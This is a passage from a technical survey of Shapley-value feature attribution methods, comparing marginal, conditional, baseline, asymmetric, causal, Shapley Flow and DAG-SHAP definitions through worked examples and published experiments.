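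*RelShap* (2026) deals with features that determine others exactly, as a postcode determines a region. In its example, the model is $\alpha x_1 + \beta x_2$, and $x_1$ determines $x_2$. When only $x_1$ is known, the method sets $x_2$ to the value $x_1$ determines. When only $x_2$ is known, it draws $x_1$ from its overall distribution, as the marginal definition does. As a result, half of the marginal attribution to $x_2$ moves to $x_1$. If the model ignores $x_2$, then $x_2$ gets zero, so in this case the method avoids the objection to conditional values. But if the model uses only $x_2$, half of the credit goes to $x_1$, which the model ignores.

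Estimating the conditional distribution adds uncertainty that KernelSHAP's standard errors leave out, whichever estimator is used. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) treats conditional Shapley importance as a statistical inference problem. It draws on copulas and on influence functions, which describe how much a single observation changes an estimate. Until such methods are in common use, a simple check is to re-estimate the conditional distribution on resampled training data and see how much the attributions change.

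## 2019 to 2020: different definitions, different attributions

In an August 2019 preprint, Sundararajan and Najmi, two researchers at Google, questioned whether conditional Shapley values are worth estimating. The theorem often cited to justify Shapley values proves that only one rule satisfies the axioms, but it doesn't determine which value function $v$ to use. Each choice of $v$ produces its own attributions, all of which are Shapley values. For this reason, Sundararajan and Najmi called the uniqueness result "meaningless" in the preprint, then softened this to "inapplicable" in the version published in 2020.

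### Credit for a feature the model ignores

Their main example has two features, $x$ and $y$, and a model that returns $y^2$. The data contain only three combinations, and the first is very rare:

| Probability | $x$ | $y$ | $y^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$ | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1-\epsilon)/2$ | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The average output is about 2.5, and the explained input is (5, 5). Every record with $x = 5$ also has $y = 5$. Under the conditional definition, knowing $x$ therefore raises the expected output to 25, just as knowing $y$ does, and whichever feature comes second adds nothing. The attribution to $x$ is

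$$\phi_x = \tfrac12(25 - 2.5) + \tfrac12(25 - 25) = 11.25,$$

and $y$ gets 11.25 too. The marginal definition gives $x$ nothing and $y$ the full 22.5.

Merrick and Taly found the same effect independently. In their version of the moving company, everyone who lifts well is a man. One of their models hires all men and ignores lifting ability. For a man who lifts well, the conditional definition attributes 0.05 each to gender and lifting ability, while the marginal definition attributes 0.10 to gender and nothing to lifting ability.

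The two papers raise different concerns about fairness audits. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an auditor will accuse a model of using a sensitive feature that it ignores. In Merrick and Taly's example, the model discriminates by gender alone, but the attributions make gender look no more important than lifting ability.

This is consistent with the axioms, which apply to $v$. Although $x$ is a dummy feature of the model $f$, it is not a dummy player in $v$, because knowing $x$ changes the expected output. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the axioms are meaningful to people only as statements about $f$.

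Supporters of conditional values reply that the credit is intended, because an attribution should measure what a feature reveals about the prediction. Frye and colleagues add that marginal values can hide a model's indirect dependence on sensitive attributes. The QII experiments included such models, whose predictions remained closely related to gender even when it was no longer an input. A conditional attribution to gender would reveal this connection, but an auditor would need the marginal value to see whether the model used gender directly.

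Marginal values also have a weakness, because they depend on the model's output for combinations of feature values that do not occur in the data. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) demonstrates this with simulated data and a model that uses only the first of two correlated features. Marginal values correctly ranked that feature first for every record, while conditional values gave the two features similar attributions. The experiment then changed the model's output only for such combinations. The model's predictions for the records in the data stayed the same, but marginal values now ranked the second feature first for more than half of them.

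### When no two records match

The reply about information does not answer another of Sundararajan and Najmi's objections, which concerns how to get conditional expectations from data. They study the most direct way, which treats the training records as the entire population. For each order of the features, the calculation is:

1. Average the model's output over all training records.
2. Take the next feature in the order and delete every record whose value for it differs from the explained input's.
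3. Average the output over the remaining records. The change in the average is that feature's contribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no features are left.

Averaging the contributions over all orders gives the attributions. With continuous features, however, exact matches are rare. If no other record shares any value with the explained input, the first feature in the order deletes every record except the explained one. That feature gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average, and the others get nothing. Since each of the $n$ features comes first equally often, they all receive

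$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - v(\emptyset)}{n},$$

whatever the model does with them.

Small changes in the data can produce this result. In the bank example, the conditional definition gave 15 to income and 45 to savings only because another applicant also had an income of exactly 40. If that applicant's income had been 40.01, the attributions would have been about 30 each. Adding a column of random ID numbers would then reduce them to about 20 each and give another 20 to the ID. The ID's share can't be justified as credit for information, because a random number contains none.

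Sundararajan and Najmi also examined data on 442 diabetes patients, with ten features (age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements) and a measure of how far the disease had progressed a year later. They trained a linear model with Lasso, a method that sets many coefficients to zero. The model kept only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, and explained 35% of the variance. When they explained 20 predictions, the conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the seven unused features, while baseline Shapley values gave them zero. They report that a tiny amount of noise in the data would make the conditional attributions to all ten features identical.

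To reduce this sensitivity, they counted values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other as equal. The two settings gave different attributions, and there was no obvious way to choose between them. It is also unclear from the study why the unused features received credit. Some may be informative because they are correlated with the three used features. But with so few patients, only a handful of records may match on two or three measurements, and then even an irrelevant feature can change the average.

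Sparsity is a problem with this estimate, not with the conditional expectation itself. The model-based estimators that Olsen and colleagues compared reduce the problem by learning from records that do not match exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi's concern still applies in a weaker form, because different estimators give different attributions and the user must choose one.

### Which other objections hold

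Sundararajan and Najmi also claim that conditional Shapley values are not linear, meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the models' attributions. They use the same data and add a second model that returns $x$. The combined model, $y^2 + x$, outputs 30 for the input (5, 5) and 3.5 on average, so each feature gets half the difference, 13.25. When they explain the two models separately, they include only the feature that each model uses. $y$ then gets 22.5 in the first model and 0 in the second, for a total of 22.5 instead of 13.25.

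The discrepancy disappears if both features are players in all three games. In the first model, $y$ gets 11.25, as before. In the second, knowing either feature raises the expected output from 1 to 5, so $y$ gets 2. The sum is 13.25, which matches the combined model. This is true in general, because

$$\mathbb{E}[f_1(X) + f_2(X) \mid X_S = x_S] = \mathbb{E}[f_1(X) \mid X_S = x_S] + \mathbb{E}[f_2(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

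and the Shapley value is additive. Sundararajan and Najmi report large failures of linearity for an ensemble of two small trees on the diabetes data. Exact values cannot fail in this way if all ten features are players throughout, so they probably explained each tree using only its own features there too.

The example does show that adding a column the model doesn't use can change the other attributions. In the model $y^2$, the attribution to $y$ is 22.5 if the data contain only $y$, but 11.25 if they also contain $x$. This is the same problem as in the objection about unused features, because $x$ gains the credit that $y$ loses.

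Their appendix tests three more properties. Applied to the model instead of $v$, all five properties compare as follows:

| Property | Conditional | Marginal | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unused feature gets zero | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
| Linearity, with the same features throughout | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Demand monotonicity | Can fail | Holds | Holds |
| Symmetry | Can fail | Can fail | Holds if the two baseline values are equal |
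| Strong monotonicity | Can fail | Can fail | Holds |

Demand monotonicity requires that if a model's output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature does not lower its attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi's counterexample is the model $100x + y$ with three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Under the conditional definition, raising $y$ from 0 to 1 while $x$ is 1 lowers $y$'s attribution from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because $y$ is 0 only when $x$ is 1, so a $y$ of 0 indicates a high output even though it slightly lowers the output itself. The supporters' reply about information also applies here. In the diabetes study, Sundararajan and Najmi saw no significant violations of demand monotonicity.

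Symmetry fails for a simpler reason. Take the model $x + y$, where the features are independent and each is either 1 or 2. If $x$ is 2 in 10% of cases and $y$ is 2 in 50%, the attributions at (2, 2) are 0.9 and 0.5. They differ because 2 is rarer for $x$, even though the model is symmetric in the two features. Marginal and conditional values are equal here because the features are independent, so the example gives no reason to prefer marginal values. The difference between the attributions is also reasonable if the purpose is to compare an input with the average case.

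Sundararajan and Najmi define strong monotonicity in terms of slopes. If one model everywhere increases at least as steeply in a feature as another does, its attribution to that feature should be at least as large in absolute value. Suppose $x$ is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, independently of $y$. At $x = 2$, the attribution to $x$ is 0.032 in the model $\sqrt{x} + y$ but 0 in the steeper model $x + y$, because 2 is the average of $x$. The marginal values are again the same.

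### Baseline Shapley and its uniqueness result

Sundararajan and Najmi propose baseline Shapley values instead. The method needs a fixed baseline $x'$ but no data distribution, so sparsity cannot affect it. Changing a feature that the model ignores never changes the output, so such a feature always gets an attribution of zero.

Sundararajan and Najmi wanted a uniqueness theorem that covers the choice of $v$ as well as the division. Efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity determine a single method when features are only present or absent, but infinitely many methods satisfy them when features can take any value in a range. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore add two conditions, demand monotonicity and affine scale invariance. The second requires that attributions not depend on a feature's units or zero point, so a temperature should get the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

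Both conditions come from the economics of cost sharing, where several customers order different quantities and have to divide the total cost. Orders start from zero, and a larger order never lowers the cost. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, studied which methods satisfy which conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi apply their results by converting any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems:

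1. Shift each feature so that its baseline value is zero, and reverse its direction if the explained value would otherwise be negative. Under affine scale invariance, this leaves the attributions unchanged.
2. Add a linear function that is steep enough to make the output rise with every feature. The original model is now the difference between two functions that never decrease.
3. Find the cost shares for both functions and subtract. Under linearity, the result is the attribution for the original model.

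For example, take the model $x_1x_2 - 3x_1$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0). Adding $3x_1$ gives $x_1x_2$, whose shares are 1/2 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$. The shares for $3x_1$ are 3 and 0. Subtracting these from the shares for $x_1x_2$ gives −2.5 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$, which are the original model's baseline Shapley values. If only one method satisfies the conditions in cost sharing, the same must be true for models.

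The printed theorem needs two corrections. First, its list of conditions leaves out efficiency, without which a method could give every feature half of its baseline Shapley value. Second, the conversion to cost sharing can fail. As Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, the economic results assume that cost shares are never negative, but attributions can be. Their counterexample gives a single feature the attribution $f(x') - f(x)$, which has the wrong sign. This method satisfies linearity and affine scale invariance, but no pair of valid cost shares can produce its attributions. It violates efficiency, so it is not an alternative to baseline Shapley.

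Lundstrom and colleagues fix the conversion by adding a condition called non-decreasing positivity, which prohibits negative attributions when the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the explained input.

Even the corrected theorem singles out one method only among those that compare the input with a single baseline, so it cannot show that a single baseline is better than a distribution of inputs.

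### Comparison with Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, also compares the explained input with a baseline. Baseline Shapley switches each feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one step. Integrated Gradients moves all features gradually and at the same time along a straight line, and adds up the effect of each feature's changes on the output:

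$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

Integrated Gradients extends the Shapley value in a different way. One can divide every feature's change into many small steps and compute Shapley values with each step as a separate player. For smooth functions, each feature's total approaches its Integrated Gradients attribution as the steps get smaller.

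Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods on the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with the explained input (5, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). The output is 216. The first feature alone would give $5^3 = 125$ and the second alone would give 1, so the baseline Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(125 - 0) + \tfrac12(216 - 1) = 170, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(216 - 125) = 46.$$

For Integrated Gradients, the slope at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line is $3(6\alpha)^2$ for both features, and its average over the line is 36. Multiplying by the changes of 5 and 1 gives

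$$\mathrm{IG}_1 = 5 \cdot 36 = 180, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_2 = 1 \cdot 36 = 36.$$

The second result satisfies a condition called proportionality. If the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions should be proportional to the features' values, here 5 to 1. In cost sharing, this means customers who order the same product pay the same price per unit. Sundararajan and Najmi consider Integrated Gradients' result slightly more principled in this example.

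But proportionality requires giving up demand monotonicity. One example is the minimum of two numbers, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of zero. At (0.5, 1), Integrated Gradients gives all of the output, 0.5, to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the whole line from the baseline. At (5, 1), $x_2$ is the smaller number and gets all of the output. Raising $x_1$ has lowered its attribution from 0.5 to 0, even though raising $x_1$ can never lower the minimum. The baseline Shapley value of $x_1$, by contrast, rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

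Friedman and Moulin show that this conflict is unavoidable for methods that satisfy linearity, dummy and scale invariance. Adding demand monotonicity gives methods that average over orders of the features, and symmetry then gives every order the same weight. Adding proportionality instead gives the cost-sharing version of Integrated Gradients. Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness theorem for Integrated Gradients had the same gap as the one for baseline Shapley. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove a corrected version in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, with efficiency and non-decreasing positivity among its axioms.

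Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley also differ in practice. Integrated Gradients requires a differentiable model, so it does not work for decision trees. With a black image as the baseline, Integrated Gradients runs the model on copies of the picture darkened to different degrees, while baseline Shapley runs it on copies in which some pixels are black and the rest are unchanged. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the second kind of image less realistic. Frye and colleagues' objection to marginal values, that they rely on unrealistic inputs, also applies to baseline Shapley.

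### Is a single baseline arbitrary?

Baseline Shapley attributions depend heavily on the reference input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example of the model $x_1x_2$ with the input (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ does not change, so $x_2$ gets all the credit. Researchers have looked for a neutral baseline, but Chen and colleagues note that one may not exist. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) adds that tabular data rarely have one, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that with a baseline of zero, a feature that records an absence as zero could never receive any credit. The all-black image in the section on SHAP has the same problem.

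Sundararajan and Najmi see the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. A rejected loan applicant cannot change her age, so an explanation meant to help her could use a baseline with the same age. Age would then get an attribution of zero, and the credit would go to features she can change, such as her education. That zero does not show that the model ignores age, so an applicant who suspects age discrimination needs a baseline with a different age.

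Merrick and Taly develop this idea further. They argue that people explain a surprising result by contrasting it with a normal one, so the person asking should choose the references. A student who received a B+ probably wants a comparison with work that received an A−, not with all submissions. In one of their case studies, a model gave a high-income borrower a predicted default risk of 0.28, which was too high for a loan. They explained this prediction by comparing it with all applications, and then with accepted ones only:

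| References | Average prediction | Recently opened accounts | Address | Credit score | Income | Debt-to-income ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Accepted applications | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Recently opened accounts are the main reason in both rows. But only the comparison with accepted applications shows that the borrower's credit score, income and debts also counted against the application.

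This answers the charge of arbitrariness when there is a clear question. Google's guidance, cited in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), recommends a single baseline only if an informative reference value exists. Without one, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over random baselines, which amounts to marginal Shapley values if the baselines come from the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) therefore lists Sundararajan and Najmi among the supporters of the marginal definition.

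An average over many baselines can also hide important effects. Merrick and Taly explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3, compared with 47 for temperature. Yet the hour had the largest attribution in absolute value in more than 60% of the comparisons with individual baselines. Its attribution was positive for some baselines and negative for others, so most of the effect cancelled out in the average. Merrick and Taly therefore recommend looking at the spread of the attributions before relying on their average, and grouping baselines that give similar explanations.

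## 2019 to 2020: causal arguments about which Shapley value to use

In October 2019, two preprints applied causal theory to the dispute over marginal and conditional Shapley values. One argued that causal reasoning justifies marginal values, while the other argued that an explanation should reflect which features cause which in the world.

Both rely on causal diagrams, which have an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. A diagram for bicycle rentals, for example, has an arrow from season to temperature. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to denote interventions in such diagrams. The ordinary conditional expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average of $Y$ among the cases where $X$ equals $x$. The interventional expectation $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is the average of $Y$ if someone sets $X$ to $x$ from outside, which removes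 every arrow into $X$. Heating the air to 30 degrees does not change the season, even though a temperature of 30 degrees is a sign of summer.

### Intervening on the model's inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that explaining a model means explaining a single causal system, the program that turns inputs into an output. They therefore separate a real person's features from the numbers entered into the model. In their diagram, each real feature has an arrow to its input and each input has an arrow to the output, but there are no arrows between inputs.

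Setting an input removes only the arrow from its real feature and leaves the other inputs alone, like overwriting the season in the bicycle data. The inputs that nobody has set therefore keep their usual joint distribution:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal definition. Deriving it doesn't require knowing how the real features affect each other, because those effects occur outside the program.

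On this view, Lundberg and Lee were mistaken to define SHAP values with conditional expectations, but the marginal expectations they used as an approximation were correct. Janzing and colleagues wrote their paper partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation, as Aas and colleagues had done. They added that the QII paper, which randomised a classifier's inputs, already contained all of their ideas, at least implicitly. Lundberg and colleagues used the same argument to justify the version of TreeSHAP that uses background data.

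Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments with linear models, where they defined a feature's correct attribution as its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average. Some tests used simulated normal data with three or ten features. Others used smartphone sensor data with 10,299 records and 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs on the sensor data, they picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict one from the other three, and explained a prediction with both the shap and shapr packages. They report that marginal values came closer to the correct attributions than conditional values did.

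This result was inevitable because their formula for the correct attribution is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model. The marginal values could differ from it only through sampling error, while the conditional values differed by definition. Aas and colleagues' simulations had the opposite bias, so neither set of experiments can show which definition is better. The case for marginal values rests on the causal argument, which is sound if the question is how the model responds to its inputs.

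### Putting causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object to the symmetry axiom because they want explanations to use causal knowledge. Suppose one feature causes another and each can be calculated exactly from the other. Symmetry then gives them equal conditional values, but someone who knows which is the cause may prefer to give it all the credit.

Frye and colleagues therefore drop symmetry and allow each order $\pi$ of the features to have its own weight:

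$$\phi_i = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\left[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\right], \qquad w(\pi) \ge 0, \quad \sum_{\pi} w(\pi) = 1.$$

The main version of asymmetric Shapley values uses only the feature orders in which known causes come before their effects, and weights these orders equally. A cause then gets credit for everything its value implies about later features, while an effect gets credit only for what it adds once the values of its causes are known. The value function is still the conditional expectation of the model's output. The user does not need a complete causal diagram, because knowing that one feature causes another is enough to rule out some orders.

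Game theorists already knew these attributions as random-order values or quasivalues. Frye and colleagues state that no other attributions satisfy efficiency, linearity and the dummy axiom, but this is true only with a further condition that excludes negative weights. With two features, for example, weights of 2 and −1 on the two possible orders also satisfy all three axioms.

One test of the method used a neural network that predicts income from census data. The causal orders placed age, sex, native country and race before the eight other features, such as education and marital status. On average over the data set, sex accounted for a relatively small share of the model's accuracy when all orders counted, but for the largest share, roughly 3%, when only the causal orders did. Sex helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, and it gets credit for this when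 it comes before them. However, a conditional expectation cannot distinguish an effect of sex from an association that arises in another way, such as from how the records were collected.

Reversing the order gives a test for discrimination. Frye and colleagues simulated two sets of university admissions with three recorded features: gender, department and test score. In the first, 62% of men and 38% of women were admitted, only because most women applied to the more competitive department. In the second, men also benefited more often from referrals that the data did not record, and the admission rates were 64% and 36%. They trained a neural network on each data set. Ordinary Shapley values cannot distinguish the two cases, since gender generally gets some credit in both. When Frye and colleagues used only orders that put department before gender, gender's average attribution was close to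 zero for the first network but not for the second.

This test measures what gender adds once the department is known, so someone must first decide that choice of department is an acceptable reason for unequal admission rates. (The formula printed for the first simulation contains an error. It makes the department most women choose the easier one, which would reverse the two admission rates.)

Another experiment used a network that detects seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. With the steps in chronological order, the attributions fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. Each recording starts at an arbitrary moment, so the first 25 steps get the credit only because they come first and the later steps add little information. The running total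 of the attributions is more useful. It closely matched the accuracy of separate networks trained on only the first part of each recording, so researchers can use it to judge how long a recording needs to be without training those networks.

### Intervening in the world

Asymmetric values restrict the orders but still treat known features as observations. Heskes and colleagues do the reverse. They keep all the orders and define the value function by an intervention:

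$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\right].$$

Heskes and colleagues start from the same expression as Janzing and colleagues, but they apply the intervention to the real features, so a change in one can affect the others. They reject the separation between features and model inputs because it leads to marginal values, which miss indirect effects. Under marginal values, a genetic marker that acts only through other features would get no credit, although people tend to see such root causes as important.

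For the model that returns $x_1$, with two normal features, a correlation of 0.8 and the input (1, 1), the attributions depend on the diagram. As in the comparison of marginal and conditional values, the difference comes from the coalition that contains only $x_2$, whose value is now the average of $x_1$ after someone sets $x_2$ to 1.

If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ and nothing else links them, setting $x_2$ to 1 raises the average of $x_1$ to 0.8, just as observing $x_2 = 1$ would. The causal Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are therefore the same as the conditional ones, 0.6 and 0.4.

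If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, so the average of $x_1$ stays at 0. The same is true if a third variable causes both. In either case, the causal values equal the marginal ones, 1 and 0.

For asymmetric Shapley values, the causal diagram determines which feature orders count. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then $x_2$ comes first and raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and $x_1$ adds the remaining 0.2. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, then $x_1$ comes first and gets all the credit. If a third variable causes both, either feature can come first, so both orders count and the result is the same as for conditional Shapley values.

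| Causal structure | Causal values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Asymmetric values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.8 |
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| A third variable causes both | 1 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.4 |
| Each influences the other | 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 |

The marginal values are (1, 0) and the conditional values are (0.6, 0.4) in every row. Heskes and colleagues consider the asymmetric result in the third row a mistake because it gives $x_2$ credit, although changing $x_2$ would affect neither $x_1$ nor the output.

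### Direct and indirect effects

Causal values also make it possible to divide each attribution into two parts. Take one order of the features, and let $P$ be the features before $i$ and $R$ those after it. The direct effect of $i$ is the change in the expected output when $i$ takes its actual value in the model and the features in $R$ do not respond:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_{P \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_P)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid do(x_P)\right].$$

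The indirect effect is the further change when they do respond:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f(x_{P \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_{P \cup i})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_{P \cup i}, X_R) \mid do(x_P)\right].$$

Averaging the direct and indirect parts separately over all orders splits each feature's Shapley value into a direct and an indirect effect. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ in the example, the 0.4 for $x_2$ is entirely indirect and the 0.6 for $x_1$ is entirely direct. This answers part of Sundararajan and Najmi's objection to crediting features the model ignores, because an auditor who saw the two parts separately would know that the model does not use $x_2$ itself.

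Heskes and colleagues applied the method to bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. A boosted-tree model predicted the daily number of rentals from the date, the season and four weather variables. Marginal values attributed its predictions mostly to temperature, while causal values attributed much more to the season. They also compared two days in 2012, 10 October and 3 December, with temperatures of about 13 degrees and predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Both the temperature and the prediction were relatively low for October and high for December. The marginal values for season and temperature were almost the same on both days. Asymmetric values attributed the predictions mostly to the season, and causal values attributed them to both season and temperature.

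Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural of the three. That is plausible for someone who wants to know why a December day was unusually busy, but the researchers did not ask any users. They also cite conflicting theories of how people judge causes. According to one, people imagine several possible sequences of events, which resembles averaging over all orders. Another theory is that people mainly credit the first cause when events happen in sequence, which would favour the asymmetric values.

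### The cost of each approach

Without symmetry, attributions can depend on a causal arrow that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues show this with a model that returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The inputs are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The average output is 1/2, and the expected output is still 1/2 when only one input is known. For a prediction of 1, whichever input comes second therefore gets the remaining 1/2, and averaging over both orders gives each input 1/4. If a user adds an arrow of strength zero from the first input to the second, the asymmetric values use only the order in which the first input comes first, so the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1/2. The causal values stay at 1/4 each.

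Causal values keep symmetry but require more causal knowledge than asymmetric values do. All four structures in the table can produce the same data, so the user must know from another source whether $x_2$ should get 0.4 or nothing, and a larger sample would not help. Asymmetric values need only a partial order of causes and effects, but that order can also be wrong, and Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal assumptions would negate the benefits. Even a complete diagram may not be enough for causal values, because some effects of interventions cannot be calculated from observational data if important variables are unmeasured.

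Heskes and colleagues therefore ask for less than a full diagram. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For each group, the user also states whether its features are correlated because of a common cause or because they influence one another. In the bicycle example, the groups were the long-term trend, the season and the weather. To fill in a missing feature, the method then uses:

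- the features in earlier groups, with either their known values or the values already drawn for them;
- the known features in the same group, but only if the features in that group influence one another;
- nothing from later groups, because effects do not change their causes.

These are ordinary conditional distributions, so the estimators from the section on correlated features still apply. Asymmetric and causal values are both available in *shapr*. The user supplies the causal order and, for causal values, specifies which groups have a common cause.

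When all features are in one group, causal values equal marginal values if a common cause explains the features' correlation, and conditional values if the features influence one another. Supporters of either definition could therefore see the other as resting on a different assumption about why the features are correlated. But Janzing and colleagues need no such assumption, because they ask only about the program.

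The algorithm printed by Heskes and colleagues does not quite match their theorem. It draws the missing features in a common-cause group separately, but they should be drawn from their joint distribution, because the common cause still links them when someone intervenes on other members of the group. The error does not affect the attributions for a linear model, but it can change them if the model contains interactions.

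Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, accepts both uses of causality. He considers it generally appropriate to vary the inputs independently when explaining a model, but explaining the system that the model describes requires considering how a change in one feature affects the others. A bank checking its software and an applicant planning to change jobs may therefore need different attributions for the same prediction.

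### Credit for arrows instead of features

A single number per feature cannot show both the feature's direct effect on the model's output and its effect through other features that it causes. *Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) therefore assigns credit to the arrows in the causal diagram. Lundberg is also the first author of the SHAP paper.

They criticise both earlier causal methods. If a root cause determines the later features, asymmetric values give it all the credit and those features none. Causal values make a feature share its credit with its effects. In the running example with $x_2$ as the cause, causal values give it a value of 0.4. If the diagram left out $x_1$ and the model predicted $0.8x_2$ directly, $x_2$ would get 0.8, although its influence on the output would be the same.

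Shapley Flow compares the explained input with a background input. At first, every feature has its background value. Each arrow in the causal graph, when activated, passes on the current value of the feature where it starts, and a feature changes only when a new value reaches it. The method activates the arrows in sequence, credits each with the resulting change in the output, and averages these credits over the permitted sequences.

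Wang and colleagues use boundaries to decide which sequences to permit. A boundary is a cut through the diagram, and everything on the output's side of it counts as the model. The credits of the arrows that cross a boundary must add up to the difference between the two outputs, and an arrow that crosses several boundaries must have the same credit at each. These conditions, together with versions of linearity and the dummy axiom, determine a unique solution.

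Suppose in the running example that $x_1 = 0.8x_2 + u$, where $u$ stands for all other influences on $x_1$. For the input (1, 1), $u$ is 0.2. If all background values are zero, the arrow from $x_2$ to $x_1$ gets 0.8, the arrow from $u$ to $x_1$ gets 0.2, and the arrow from $x_1$ to the output gets 1. A boundary just before the output gives the marginal values, 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In the same diagram, a boundary just after the root causes gives 0.8 for $x_2$ and 0.2 for $u$, which match the asymmetric values.

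The credits leaving $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 1.8, not 1, because the influence of $x_2$ is counted once on its way to $x_1$ and again on its way to the output. Anyone who wants a single ranking of the features must choose a boundary. Shapley Flow also requires knowing how each feature responds to its causes, not just the causal order.

In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) return to giving each feature one number. Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on one arrow at a time, fixing the value that the arrow transmits and leaving the feature's other arrows alone. It averages over all orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its outgoing arrows, and the features' attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average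 output.

Suppose $X_1$ influences the output directly and also through $X_2$. Asymmetric values always put $X_1$ before $X_2$, so $X_1$ never gets credit for an interaction between them. In DAG-SHAP, the direct arrow from $X_1$ to the output can come after the one from $X_2$. This reduces the problem with the arrow of zero strength. The second input's direct arrow comes after the first's in two of the three permitted orders, so the attributions are 1/6 and 1/3 instead of 0 and 1/2. They still differ from the attributions without the arrow, which are 1/4 each. In the running example, where there is no interaction, DAG-SHAP gives the same (0.2, 0.8) as asymmetric values.

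Sun and colleagues argue for their method with another example. $X_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus an independent variable with the same distribution, the output is the larger of the two, and the explained input is (1, 2). They report 3/2 for $X_1$ and 1/2 for $X_2$, and consider this right because $X_1$ also acts through $X_2$. But their calculation starts from an output of 0 and elsewhere averages over the random part of $X_2$. If it instead starts from the average output, which is 1, each feature gets 1/2. If it uses zeros throughout, each gets 1. Asymmetric values give the same results in both cases.

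For their experiments, Sun and colleagues built a benchmark by splitting features with several outgoing arrows into copies, one for each arrow. They computed attributions for the copies and added them up. The table shows each method's average absolute difference from the benchmark when explaining neural networks:

| Method | Simulated data | Census income | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAG-SHAP | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
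| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

The benchmark strongly favours DAG-SHAP, because giving each arrow its own copy of a feature amounts to treating the arrows as the players. The differences show how far the other definitions depart from DAG-SHAP, not how well any of them explains a prediction. Sun and colleagues also left out Shapley Flow, arguing that it gives features with causes no contribution of their own. They could have included it by adding a separate source such as $u$ to the diagram, as in the running example.

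## 2020: choosing the definition by the purpose of the explanation

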